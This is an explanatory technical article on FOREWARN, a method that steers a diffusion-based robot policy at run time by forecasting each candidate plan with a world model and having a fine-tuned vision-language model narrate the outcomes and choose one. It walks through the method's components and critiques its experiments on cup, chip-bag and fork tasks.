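# FOREWARN: steering a robot policy at run time with a world model and a vision-language model

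## The problem of choosing among a robot's own plans

FOREWARN is a method for making a trained robot act as its user wants without retraining it. The robot's control model proposes several ways of carrying out a task, and a second model predicts what would follow from each. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, then describes the predicted outcomes in words and picks the plan that best fits the request. Yilin Wu, Gokul Swamy and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University developed FOREWARN with Ran Tian of UC Berkeley. They first described it in a February preprint, *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). They presented the work orally at a workshop on world models at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and published it in the proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems, held in Los Angeles that June.

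### Several behaviors in one policy

A robot's policy is the function that turns what it observes into what it does next. Many policies learn by imitation. People steer the arm through a task by remote control, and the model learns to produce similar commands from similar camera images. But people do the same task in different ways. For the cup task in the FOREWARN experiments, the team recorded 50 demonstrations of grasping the cup by the handle and 50 of grasping it by the rim, with the gripper touching the inner surface. Averaging these would be useless, since there may be nothing to hold halfway between the handle and the rim. The policy has to keep both as separate behavior modes, meaning distinct ways of doing the task, and commit to one on each attempt.

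FOREWARN's base policy, the trained and frozen model that proposes the robot's actions, does this by diffusion, a technique borrowed from image generators. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted it to robots. The model starts from a command sequence that is pure random noise and cleans it up step by step:

$$\mathbf{a}^{(n-1)} = \alpha\left(\mathbf{a}^{(n)} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(o_t, \mathbf{a}^{(n)}, n) + \text{fresh noise}\right)$$

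Here $\mathbf{a}^{(n)}$ is the command sequence with $n$ denoising steps left, and $o_t$ is the robot's current observation. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the sequence, $\gamma$ sets how much of that estimate to subtract, and $\alpha$ rescales the result. The last step produces an action plan, a series of gripper positions, rotations and openings that the robot could carry out next.

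The random starting point helps determine which mode the plan ends up in, though the fresh noise added along the way can move it from one mode to another. Chi and colleagues show this with a robot pushing a T-shaped block, which it can approach from the left or right. Their policy produces both approaches and sticks to one within each attempt. Of the older methods they compared it with, two favored one side and another failed to commit to either. So a diffusion policy run twice on the same camera image can produce two quite different plans, and a person or another system can choose between them.

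### One mug, three outcomes

Wu and colleagues introduce the problem with a robot asked to serve a guest a mug of water from a table. In one plan, the robot picks up the mug by the handle and serves the water. In another, it lifts the mug securely but dips its gripper in the water. In a third, it knocks the mug over.

Knocking over the mug is a failure of competence and would be wrong under nearly any request. Grasping the mug by the rim, with the gripper in the water, is a failure of alignment, meaning that the behavior doesn't fit what the user wants. The grasp works and resembles half of what the demonstrators showed, and it is wrong only because someone is about to drink. In one of the paper's test instructions, the user tells the robot that the handle has oil on it, which makes the rim grasp the right one. More practice at grasping would not teach the robot which grasp to use, because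 that depends on the request.

FOREWARN treats both failures as errors of selection. Wu and colleagues argue that a base policy that fails may still be capable of the right behavior but assign it too little probability. Methods that choose among a policy's own proposals at run time, an approach called policy steering, all assume this. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a policy that can generate viable actions but struggles to select among them. This diagnosis is hard to dispute for the gripper in the water, because the demonstrations included both grasps. It also fits the knocked-over mug if the policy topples only one mug in three, since it then has plenty of good plans to choose from. But if the mug has an unfamiliar shape, the policy may have no good plan to select.

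The paper also uses "alignment" in a second sense. The "latent alignment" in its subtitle is a training step that teaches the VLM to read latent states, the compact lists of numbers that the world model uses to represent a situation. This step does not directly concern anyone's wishes. A VLM could read every latent state correctly, describe a plan that puts the gripper in the water, and still choose that plan.

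### The steering objective

Wu and colleagues write the problem as a single formula:

$$\mathbf{a}_t^{\star} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_t \in \{\mathbf{a}_t^1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_t^K\}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{o}_t \sim \mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid o_t, \mathbf{a}_t)}\big[\,R(\mathbf{o}_t;\ell)\,\big]$$

At time $t$ the robot has an observation $o_t$, consisting of camera images and readings of its own gripper. The base policy independently samples $K$ plans, $\mathbf{a}_t^1$ to $\mathbf{a}_t^K$. Given the present observation and a plan, $\mathcal{P}$ is the probability distribution over the observations $\mathbf{o}_t$ that the robot would record while carrying out the plan. The task description $\ell$ is the request in ordinary words, and the reward $R$ scores how well those future observations fit it. Since the same plan can turn out differently, $\mathbb{E}$ averages the reward over possible futures.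 The $\arg\max$ returns the plan with the highest average reward, $\mathbf{a}_t^{\star}$.

As an invented example, let $R$ be 1 if the guest gets a clean mug of water and 0 otherwise. A handle plan that works eight times in ten scores 0.8. A rim plan that never drops the mug scores 0, the same as a plan that is certain to knock it over. If $\ell$ is changed to specify that the handle is oily, and $R$ is 1 for any secure grasp elsewhere, the rim plan's score rises to 1 and the handle plan's falls to 0, although the plans and the physics have not changed.

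Solving this requires prediction, which means working out what $\mathcal{P}$ would produce for each plan, and verification, which means judging the result with $R$. Rejecting the plan that topples the mug mostly takes prediction, because a spill is obviously bad. Rejecting the plan that puts the gripper in the water takes both, because the system must foresee where the fingers will go and also know something about serving drinks.

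Control engineers have long used model-predictive control, which simulates several options, scores them and acts on the best. It usually needs a physics model $\mathcal{P}$ with few variables and a reward $R$ that someone can write down. It is hard to build such a model for a bag of chips that deforms in the gripper, or to write a reward for serving water politely. FOREWARN therefore replaces $\mathcal{P}$ with a world model, a learned model that predicts the outcome of a given action plan. It replaces $R$ with a VLM, which acts as the verifier and judges which plan best fits the task. Wu and colleagues considered giving the plans directly to the VLM and having it handle the whole problem, but decided against it because VLMs are not trained on low-level motor commands.

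### Is judging a plan easier than making one?

Wu and colleagues justify this division of labor by arguing that, for many problems, verifying a solution is much easier than generating one, so a verifier should need less data than a better policy would. For example, someone who needs an evening to solve a sudoku can check the finished grid in a minute. One of the two works they cite for this claim is Stephen Cook's classic paper in complexity theory. A conjecture in that field, P ≠ NP, holds that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Even if true, the conjecture guarantees only that such problems exist, not that robot tasks such as picking up a mug are among them.

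The other is *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), whose first author is also on the FOREWARN team. It tests language models that summarize text. Training a separate judge on human preferences, and then improving the summarizer against that judge, worked better than training the summarizer directly on the same preferences. A judge much smaller than the summarizer also picked the best of many summaries about as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Further experiments removed this gap in difficulty. With two-word summaries, the advantage of the separate judge shrank to about one percentage point at best, and when summaries were scored by word overlap with a reference summary, it disappeared. These results strengthen the case for ordinary summaries, but they also show that the advantage depends on the task.

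Robots pose a further difficulty because a robot's verifier has to judge something that has not happened yet. A summary is complete when the judge sees it, and in the setting of Swamy and colleagues the effect of each step is known exactly, since a step only adds a word to the text. The argument therefore supports the $R$ half of the objective but not the $\mathcal{P}$ half, which matters because FOREWARN's own failures arise mainly in prediction. The argument is a reasonable motive for the design, but it falls well short of showing that steering a robot is easy.

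### What selection can gain

Suppose for a moment that the verifier is perfect. If each sampled plan is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $K$ are bad with probability $(1-p)^K$, and at least one is good with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated attempts by language models. It gives the following values:

| Chance that one plan is good | $K=1$ | $K=6$ | $K=100$ |
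|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that succeeds one time in ten could, in theory, succeed nearly half the time with six tries and a perfect judge. FOREWARN samples 100 plans and condenses them into six candidates, so the last column better estimates its highest possible success rate, as long as the condensing keeps rare good plans. The bottom row does not improve with any number of samples, which is why *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a later steering system, lets the verifier answer "none".

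These figures are upper limits. A verifier that picks at random among six plans leaves the chance of success at the original 0.1, and one that favors bad plans lowers it. Choosing is easier in programming, where automatic checks can identify a working answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) raised the share of real software issues that a model solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. A robot has no such check to run before it moves, and some mistakes, such as spilling water, can't be undone.

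The formula also applies to each situation separately, not to an average over situations. Suppose $p = 0.2$ in half of a robot's situations and $p = 0$ in the other half, so that it succeeds one time in ten on average. With six samples, the average chance that at least one succeeds is 0.37, not the 0.47 the formula gives for $p = 0.1$. A hundred samples bring it to 0.50, and more can't raise it further because half of the situations have no chance of success. Language models show a milder form of this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly, as a power law.

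At some moments the candidates barely differ, so choosing among them matters little. In *DIVER*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of a policy's sampled actions across 500 simulated runs. The candidates were nearly alike while the arm moved through free space or carried an object, but they diverged at a few short moments, such as just before a grasp. Park and colleagues concentrated their verifier's training on those moments. Selecting among candidates raised task success by up to 13.6% over taking a single sample. The mug scene is a favorable case for selection because the robot is about to decide where to put its fingers.

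### Earlier verifiers

Before FOREWARN, one option was to let a person choose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, had users click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path, or push the arm by hand. The simplest of their methods samples a batch of plans and runs the one closest to the user's input. Others bend the denoising process itself toward that input. Usefully, they counted doing the intended task separately from doing a task successfully, which is the distinction the mug scene draws. In a toy kitchen, where the robot could put a bowl in the microwave or in the sink, three of their conditions came out like this:

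| Steering | Intended task, success | Intended task, failure | Other task, success | Other task, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 4% | 56% | 6% |
| Click that biases the denoising | 55% | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| Pushing the arm | 30% | 59% | 7% | 4% |

Pushing the arm conveyed the user's intention in 89% of cases, but execution failed in most of them because the push left the robot in positions from which the policy had not learned to continue. Picking from a batch of plans succeeded physically in every run of a simulated block-stacking task, but only 33% of runs went for the block the user meant, since the intended plan was often missing from the batch. FOREWARN also picks from a batch, so it runs only what the policy itself proposed, which is safer, but it cannot choose a plan that the batch lacks. *RoboPrompt* (2026) continues the work on human guidance by turning sparse hints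 from a user into a rough motion that the base policy then refines.

*Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person with a value function, a model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. Nakamoto and colleagues trained it on about 175,000 demonstrations from two large collections of robot recordings, crudely labeling the last three steps of each demonstration as success and all earlier steps as not. At run time the function scores several sampled actions, and the robot is more likely to take those with higher scores. The method targets failures of competence, such as letting a slippery plastic pepper fall from the gripper or dropping a mushroom short of its cloth. Nakamoto and colleagues report gains for all five policies they tried. But when *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) paired the method with OpenVLA, a policy that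 follows written instructions, it did worse in simulated tests than OpenVLA alone.

Even a reliable value function of this kind would have trouble choosing how to pick up the guest's water. Demonstrations of picking up a cup earn the same reward whether the gripper closed on the handle or went inside, so the labels don't distinguish the two grasps. A person sees the difference at once but has to stand by for every choice. Wu and colleagues wanted a verifier that works unattended and can still interpret a request nobody anticipated in training. A VLM has much of the necessary common sense about cups and guests, but it can't predict what a series of motor commands will do to a mug, so the world model makes that prediction.

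## How FOREWARN predicts, describes and selects

### From a hundred plans to six

The base policy takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist and another in front of the robot, along with the gripper's position, rotation and opening. It produces each action plan in 16 denoising steps. Wu and colleagues say each plan has 64 commands, which the robot carries out at 15 per second, so a plan lasts a little over four seconds. But their table of settings lists 120 to 140 commands for the same policy. If the robot executes that many, the 64-step forecast described below covers only about the first half of the motion, unless the team subsampled the commands beforehand.

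FOREWARN samples 100 plans and condenses them to six, because many are likely to be near copies and describing all 100 in words would be slow. The paper gives two accounts of this step. In the main text, the method is non-maximum suppression, following *MotionLM* (2023), which forecasts how road users will move. This technique usually keeps one highly ranked candidate, discards everything within a set distance of it, and repeats with the rest. *MotionLM* uses it to find the distinct outcomes among many simulated futures, such as one car passing or yielding to another, and to estimate the probability of each.

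In the appendix, the method is K-means clustering. It sorts the plans into six groups, computes the average of each group, reassigns every plan to the nearest average, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It measures distance by dynamic time warping, which lines up similar moments in two plans even if one is slower. The cost of matching the first $i$ commands of plan $x$ with the first $j$ commands of plan $y$ is

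$$D(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two single gripper poses. A slow reach for the handle and a fast one therefore end up close together, while a reach for the rim stays apart. The average trajectory of each group becomes one of the six candidates.

Which account is right affects what the robot does. Standard non-maximum suppression keeps plans that the policy sampled, but an average may be a plan that the policy never sampled. The average of twenty handle grasps is probably a smoother handle grasp. But averaging a group that mixes handle and rim grasps can produce a reach for the empty space between them, which is the problem that a diffusion policy is supposed to avoid. The world model's forecast may show such a plan failing, since it is based on the same averaged plan that the robot would execute. But the model's training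 recordings contain no averaged plans, so its forecasts of them may be less reliable.

For clustering, FOREWARN represents each command with seven numbers, three for the gripper's position and four for its rotation, and leaves out how far the gripper is open. Clustering therefore cannot distinguish two plans that follow the same path but close the fingers at different moments, even though one may grasp the cup and the other may push it over.

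Condensing the 100 plans into six candidates also removes information about how common each behavior was. If 70 plans grasp the rim and 10 grasp the handle, each behavior may end up as one candidate, and the VLM isn't given the counts. This helps with steering, because the base policy is assumed to give the right behavior too little probability. But with only six groups, K-means will probably put a good plan that turns up once in 100 samples into a larger group of worse ones.

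### Forecasting each plan

FOREWARN passes the six plans to a world model based on DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). DreamerV3 normally trains an agent by having it practice inside a learned simulation, but FOREWARN uses only the simulation.

An encoder compresses the current camera images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, into a latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and one command. It repeats this for each of the plan's 64 commands, starting each time from its own last prediction. Early errors can grow because there are no camera images of the future to correct them. A decoder can turn latent states back into images, which the team used to train the model and choose its best version.

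Each latent state $z_t$ has a memory part $h_t$ of 512 numbers and a random part $s_t$ of 32 numbers:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t) \;\text{ or }\; s_t \sim q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

The function $g$ updates the memory after each command $a_{t-1}$. The random part represents what the memory does not determine, such as whether a loose grip will hold. The model can predict it from memory alone, using $p$, or infer it from memory and an actual observation $o_t$, using $q$. Standard DreamerV3 uses discrete categories for the random part, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes, whereas FOREWARN uses continuous values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two as options within the same architecture.

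Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}.$$

The dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and adjusts $p$, so the model learns to predict what it would have inferred from the next camera image. The representation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ measures the same gap but adjusts $q$, which pushes the encoder toward latent states that are easy to predict. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ compares the decoded images with the real ones.

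These losses conflict. A latent state that was always zero would be perfectly predictable but useless. The reconstruction loss prevents this by requiring enough information to redraw the scene. Hafner and colleagues also stop training for predictability once the gap between $p$ and $q$ falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. Wu and colleagues describe the representation loss as the term that keeps latent states informative, but in DreamerV3 it makes them predictable, and the information comes mainly from the reconstruction loss.

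Reconstruction quality is measured by how well the image can be redrawn from a latent state, so it can give little weight to small details that matter greatly to a robot. In a 64-by-64 image, moving a fingertip from outside the rim to inside it may change only a few pixels, while the table fills hundreds. The wrist camera reduces this problem because it shows the fingers up close.

DreamerV3 normally also has a loss for predicting rewards, because an agent practicing in the simulation needs a score to improve. Wu and colleagues dropped this loss because their recordings contain no rewards. FOREWARN doesn't need it, since the VLM judges the outcomes, and a world model with no built-in goal works equally well for a user who wants the handle and one who wants the rim. The drawback is that nothing in the world model's training makes the position of the fingers more important than the pattern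 on the tablecloth.

### Why the recordings include failures

The team trained a separate world model for each of three tasks: grasping a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and moving a fork into a bowl. For each task, they recorded 250 runs of the base policy and added the 100 demonstrations the policy had learned from. They used 300 of these recordings for training and kept 50 for testing.

The 250 runs include both successes and failures, and the method depends on the failures. A model trained only on demonstrations would have no examples of a falling mug, so it would tend to predict a successful grasp for every plan, and the VLM would have nothing to reject. The demonstrations add successful grasps, which the policy produces too rarely on its own.

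Wu and colleagues connect this mixture to research on learning to search, in which a system learns the components it needs to plan at run time instead of only imitating. Classical versions search widely by acting in the real world, which is slow and can break things. FOREWARN searches inside the world model and only among the policy's own plans. The team cites earlier theoretical work to argue that this preserves many of the classical guarantees, as long as the training data mix the policy's own runs with demonstrations.

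FOREWARN avoids retraining the base policy, but preparing the system for a new task took another 250 robot runs, more than twice the number of demonstrations the policy needed, and someone had to describe the recordings by hand.

### One future for each plan

The random part of the latent state lets the world model forecast a range of futures for the same plan. FOREWARN does not use this ability. At each step it takes the mean of the predicted distribution, which Wu and colleagues also call the most likely prediction, and it passes on a single future $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_t$ for each plan. The average reward in the steering objective thus becomes the reward of one forecast:

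$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\mathbf{z}_t;\ell)\big] \;\longrightarrow\; R(\bar{\mathbf{z}}_t;\ell).$$

This discards information about risk. Suppose one handle grasp would work 95 times in 100 and another only 60. The most likely future is a successful grasp in both cases, so the VLM may receive the same description for both plans and have no basis for choosing the safer one. The system also can't account for how bad an unlikely outcome would be. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of tipping water over someone's laptop may look as good as one without that risk. And if the mug could either stay in the gripper or slip out, the mean of the two latent states may correspond to neither outcome.

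The team explains that they cannot reset the real world to exactly the same state, so each recorded plan has only one outcome. This is a good reason for pairing each plan with one description during training. At run time, the system could still sample ten futures per plan and describe each of them, although that would mean sixty descriptions instead of six.

### Teaching the VLM to read latent states

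The VLM is Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with about 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It normally uses an image encoder to turn pictures into tokens, the units a language model processes. Wu and colleagues replaced this encoder with the world model. The VLM receives the world model's predicted latent states directly, which avoids decoding them into images and encoding those images again.

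Neighboring latent states differ very little, so FOREWARN keeps only 16 of the 64, or about one for every quarter of a second. A single linear layer then turns each one into a token:

$$e_k = W z_k + b, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 16.$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned. A linear layer can only rescale, mix and shift numbers, which leaves most of the interpretation to the language model. The input is also very short because it uses one token for everything the world model predicts about a moment, whereas an image usually needs one for each small patch.

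Llama's original training did not include such tokens, so the team trained it to interpret them with question-and-answer examples. Each example pairs the 16 latent tokens for a stretch of recorded motion with a request to describe what the robot does. The correct answer is a behavior narration, a one-sentence description that a person wrote after looking at the recording. The narrations specify details of the contact, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", because "the robot grasps the cup" would not help in choosing between the handle and the rim.

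In these examples, the input latent tokens contain what the world model predicts from the first moment and the plan, while the narration given as the answer describes what the cameras then recorded. The VLM therefore learns to state what happened even where the prediction is somewhat off. It may learn to correct for mistakes that the world model makes regularly, but it can only learn to guess when the mistakes follow no pattern.

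To adapt the VLM, the team used low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each of the model's weight matrices $\theta_0$ and learns a small correction beside it. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer with input $x$ computes

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x.$$

If $\theta_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $\theta_B$ is a $k \times r$ matrix and $\theta_A$ is an $r \times d$ matrix, with $r$ much smaller than $k$ and $d$. FOREWARN uses $r = 8$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training then adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves like the original. After training, adding $\theta_B\theta_A$ to $\theta_0$ gives a single matrix, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

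FOREWARN's training changes 0.2664% of the VLM's parameters, roughly 29 million. This small change suits the method, which later relies on the same model's common sense about guests and oily handles. A few hundred recordings don't teach that knowledge, and heavier retraining on them could erode it.

The world model stays frozen while the VLM learns to narrate, so this training changes how the VLM interprets the latent states but not what they contain. If the latent states don't encode where the fingers touched the cup, the VLM can't recover that information, no matter how many narrations it trains on.

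### Choosing among six sentences

Once it has six narrations, FOREWARN queries the same VLM again, this time in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues write the two queries as nested functions:

$$\mathbf{a}_t^{\star} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_t \in \{\mathbf{a}_t^1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_t^6\}} \mathbb{E}\Big[R^{\text{VLM}}\big(\mathcal{T}^{\text{VLM}}(\mathbf{z}_t;\ell);\ell\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}^{\text{VLM}}$ turns a plan's predicted latent states into a narration, and $R^{\text{VLM}}$ judges that narration against the task description $\ell$. The formula is an idealization, because the VLM answers a multiple-choice question rather than computing a numerical reward. The prompt lists the six narrations, the task and any special condition, with the task description as the most important rule. It also includes an instruction to assume that the robot will carry out each option exactly as described.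 The VLM repeats its chosen narration and adds a one-sentence reason.

This means the team doesn't have to write a reward by hand. But the choice alone doesn't show how much better the chosen plan was than the others, so the system has no score for deciding when to stop and ask the user. VLM verifiers can also be overconfident, a problem that *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses.

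The prompt allows the VLM to output "none of them" if no option meets the goal or all of them are high-risk. FOREWARN can therefore reject a whole batch in principle, although Wu and colleagues list detecting a batch without any suitable plan as future work.

### Serving the water

For the request to serve a cup of water to a guest, the chain runs as follows:

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Base policy samples plans | 100 plans |
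| Clustering condenses them | 6 plans |
| World model forecasts 64 steps per plan | 384 latent states |
| System keeps every fourth state | 96 latent states |
| Linear layer converts them | 96 latent tokens, 16 per plan |
| VLM describes each plan | 6 sentences |
| VLM compares the sentences with the request | 1 choice |

Wu and colleagues show three of the six sentences from one such run. In one, the robot "seizes the cup through its interior". In another, it fails to grasp the cup securely, and in the third it tries to take the cup by the handle. The VLM chooses the handle plan and explains that this is the best way to serve the guest without spilling or contaminating the drink. The robot then carries out the plan without reconsidering it. In the fork task, the whole process runs twice, once for picking up the fork and once for placing it in the bowl.

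FOREWARN gives the VLM the details about the guest and the water only at the last step, when the VLM selects a plan. The prompt for the narrations mentions only that the robot aims to grasp a cup from the table, so the VLM describes the plans without any information about what the user cares about. The narrations are therefore reusable. If the user had warned about oil on the handle, the six narrations would have been the same, and only the choice would have changed.

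A detail missing from the narration can't influence the decision. Each plan reaches the VLM as 16 latent states of 544 numbers, 8,704 in all, and the VLM describes it in one sentence. If the narration for both the rim plan and the handle plan were "the robot picks up the cup", the VLM would have no basis for choosing between them, even if the latent states clearly showed the fingers in the water. Similarly, two plans may both grasp the handle, but one tilts the cup and spills a little. If both narrations mention only the handle, the VLM can't tell which plan to avoid, and the instruction to take each description at face value discourages it from suspecting a spill.

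The narrations seem to draw on a small set of distinctions. The team's published code stores one behavior-mode label per recording. When Wu and colleagues compared ways of scoring narrations for the cup task, they used three categories: grasping by the handle, grasping by the rim, and failing to grasp. The sentences within a category probably differ more in wording than in content. A user can phrase a request in any way, but the VLM can act on it only if it concerns something the narrations mention. The warning about oil works because the narrations distinguish the handle from the rim. The VLM could interpret a request to keep the cup level just as easily, but the request could not change the choice unless someone had mentioned tilting when labeling the recordings.

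## What the robot experiments found

### Three tasks, each with two requests

Wu and colleagues ran their tests on a Franka Emika robot arm with two cameras. They replaced the gripper's standard fingers with 3D-printed ones, which flex slightly and touch more of an object's surface.

The robot had to grasp a cup, pick up a bag of chips, or put a fork in a bowl. Each task had an original request and a changed one that required different behavior. For the cup, the original request is the one about the guest's water, which requires gripping the handle, and the changed one is the warning about oil, which requires gripping the rim. The original bag request is to touch as little of the bag as possible, to avoid crushing the chips, so the best grip is at the edge. The changed request is for maximum stability, so squeezing the middle is better. The fork task has more combinations because the demonstrators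 picked up the fork by the tines or the handle and dropped it from high or low, with 25 demonstrations of each combination.

A steering trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the task in the way the user wants. For the guest's request, a secure grasp of the rim is therefore a failure, and so is knocking over the cup. Wang and colleagues counted these two kinds of failure separately in their toy kitchen, but FOREWARN combines them in one number.

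### Describing what a plan will do

Before steering anything, the team checked whether the VLM's narrations were true. They gave each method recordings the models had not trained on and compared its description with what the robot had actually done. The authors themselves judged each description right or wrong. Averaged over the tasks, the accuracies were:

| Method | Input to the model that writes the narration | Accuracy |
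|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | Predicted latent states | 0.82 |
| FOREWARN with true futures | Latent states computed from the real later images | 0.85 |
| VLM-Act | Current images and the plan's raw commands, as text | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, predicted images | 16 images decoded from the world model's forecast | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, real images | 16 images from the actual run | 0.52 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the system has to forecast. Forecasting lowers accuracy by about three percentage points, a surprisingly small drop, so most of FOREWARN's wrong narrations would probably have been wrong even if the system had been given the real future. In those cases, either the encoder loses the relevant detail or the VLM misinterprets it.

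VLM-Act tests whether the world model is needed. It is the same Llama model, fine-tuned on the same narrations, but it must work out the consequences of the motor commands by itself. The team added hints to the prompt to help it interpret the commands. Its score of 0.37 is close to what guessing would achieve with three equally common outcomes, such as a handle grasp, a rim grasp and a failed grasp.

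Differences in training complicate this comparison. The team trained VLM-Act with its weights compressed to 4 bits, one example at a time, and at a lower learning rate than FOREWARN's VLM. FOREWARN's world model also had to reconstruct the camera images at every step of the recordings, while VLM-Act got a single sentence for a whole stretch of motion. So the result is good evidence that a VLM doesn't learn to simulate a gripper from a few hundred labeled recordings, but weaker evidence that it couldn't learn to with better training.

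GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 general-purpose model, received no robot training. Its accuracy fell from 0.52 on real images to 0.35 on predicted ones, so the decoded forecasts were harder to interpret. Even with real images, it was far less accurate than FOREWARN. In one recording, the robot grips the middle of a bag, but GPT-4o described an edge grasp from both the predicted and the real images. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of fine-tuning, and I see no reason to doubt that it helped.

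But the comparison also changes the model and the form of the input. The paper doesn't test a Llama model fine-tuned on the decoded images, so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from reading latent states directly. GPT-4o's score is also a poor guide to how newer models would perform. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues used a Gemini model to narrate decoded forecasts without fine-tuning it.

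The team also had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how closely each narration matched the correct one. They chose this score after trying two standard text-similarity measures on 48 cup narrations, 16 for each of three outcomes. Those measures could not cleanly separate narrations of different outcomes, because "grasps the cup by the handle" and "grasps the cup by the rim" share most of their words. GPT-4o's ratings separated them with a threshold of roughly 0.7. FOREWARN averaged 0.84 on the cup and 0.71 on the bag, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for VLM-Act.

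It is unclear how many recordings the accuracies are based on, because Wu and colleagues give 50 in the table's caption and 30 in the text. Their printed margins, mostly a few hundredths, reflect variation across three rounds of fine-tuning or three queries to GPT-4o, but not the chance involved in which recordings were tested. An accuracy of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 50 recordings and about 0.07 with 30. The three-point drop from forecasting could therefore easily be noise, though the 30-point lead over GPT-4o on real images is too large to be.

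### Choosing the right plan

For the steering test, the robot carried out whichever plan each method selected. Two further baselines use FOREWARN's world model but skip the narrations. One is a small classifier that predicts success or failure from a plan's latent states, after which the system picks at random among the plans it approves. The other, which the team calls VLM-DynLat-Category, is a VLM that receives the request and the latent states of all six plans and directly outputs the numbers of the suitable ones. The success rates for the cup and the bag were:

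| Method | Cup, original | Bag, original | Cup, changed | Bag, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FOREWARN | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| VLM-DynLat-Category | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Success classifier | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| VLM-Act | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the fork task, FOREWARN raised the success rate from 0.1 to 0.7 on the original request and from 0.3 to 0.6 on the changed one, where the classifier's success rate was 0.2. Across all three tasks, FOREWARN's average success rate was 0.73 on the original requests, compared with 0.20 for the base policy, and 0.70 on the changed ones, compared with 0.40.

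Some of this improvement could come from condensing 100 plans into six, which makes rare behaviors more prominent before any model judges them. The team did not test a random choice among the six, but VLM-Act comes close to such a test because its narrations are so often wrong. It did about as well as the base policy, so the condensing step probably contributes little by itself.

The base policy never receives the request, yet its score rose in every task when the request changed, probably because the changed requests happen to match behavior it already produces more often. Its two cup scores suggest that it grasps the handle successfully in about 30% of attempts and the rim in about 50%, and fails in the remaining 20%. If so, it already picks up the cup about 80% of the time, which is also FOREWARN's success rate. Steering therefore seems to have mostly improved alignment on the cup, by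 making the robot use the grasp the user wanted, without clearly making it less likely to drop the cup or knock it over. The same sum for the bag is 60%, compared with 70% for FOREWARN. These are rough estimates from few trials.

### What the changed requests test

The classifier matched FOREWARN on the original requests. It is also tiny compared with FOREWARN's 11-billion-parameter VLM, so the language model adds little for a robot that will only receive one request. FOREWARN's advantage is on the changed requests, where the classifier's performance dropped sharply.

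The way the team built the classifier made that collapse certain. They trained it on success labels for the original request, and it has no input for a new one, so the system keeps choosing handle grasps even when someone says the handle is oily. The classifier's score of 0.0 on the cup shows that it had learned the original task well, because a classifier that had learned nothing would have picked the rim about as often as the base policy does.

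VLM-DynLat-Category is a fairer comparison because its prompt includes the request. It matched FOREWARN on the original cup request but fell from 0.8 to 0.3 on the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a VLM needs the outcomes described in words before it can reason about them under a new request.

A related experiment points to a simpler explanation. Here each method judged one plan at a time and predicted whether it would succeed or fail, using 20 recorded runs each for the cup and the bag. The averages were:

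| Method | Original requests | Changed requests |
|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| VLM judging without narration | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Success classifier | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| VLM-Act | 0.63 | 0.58 |

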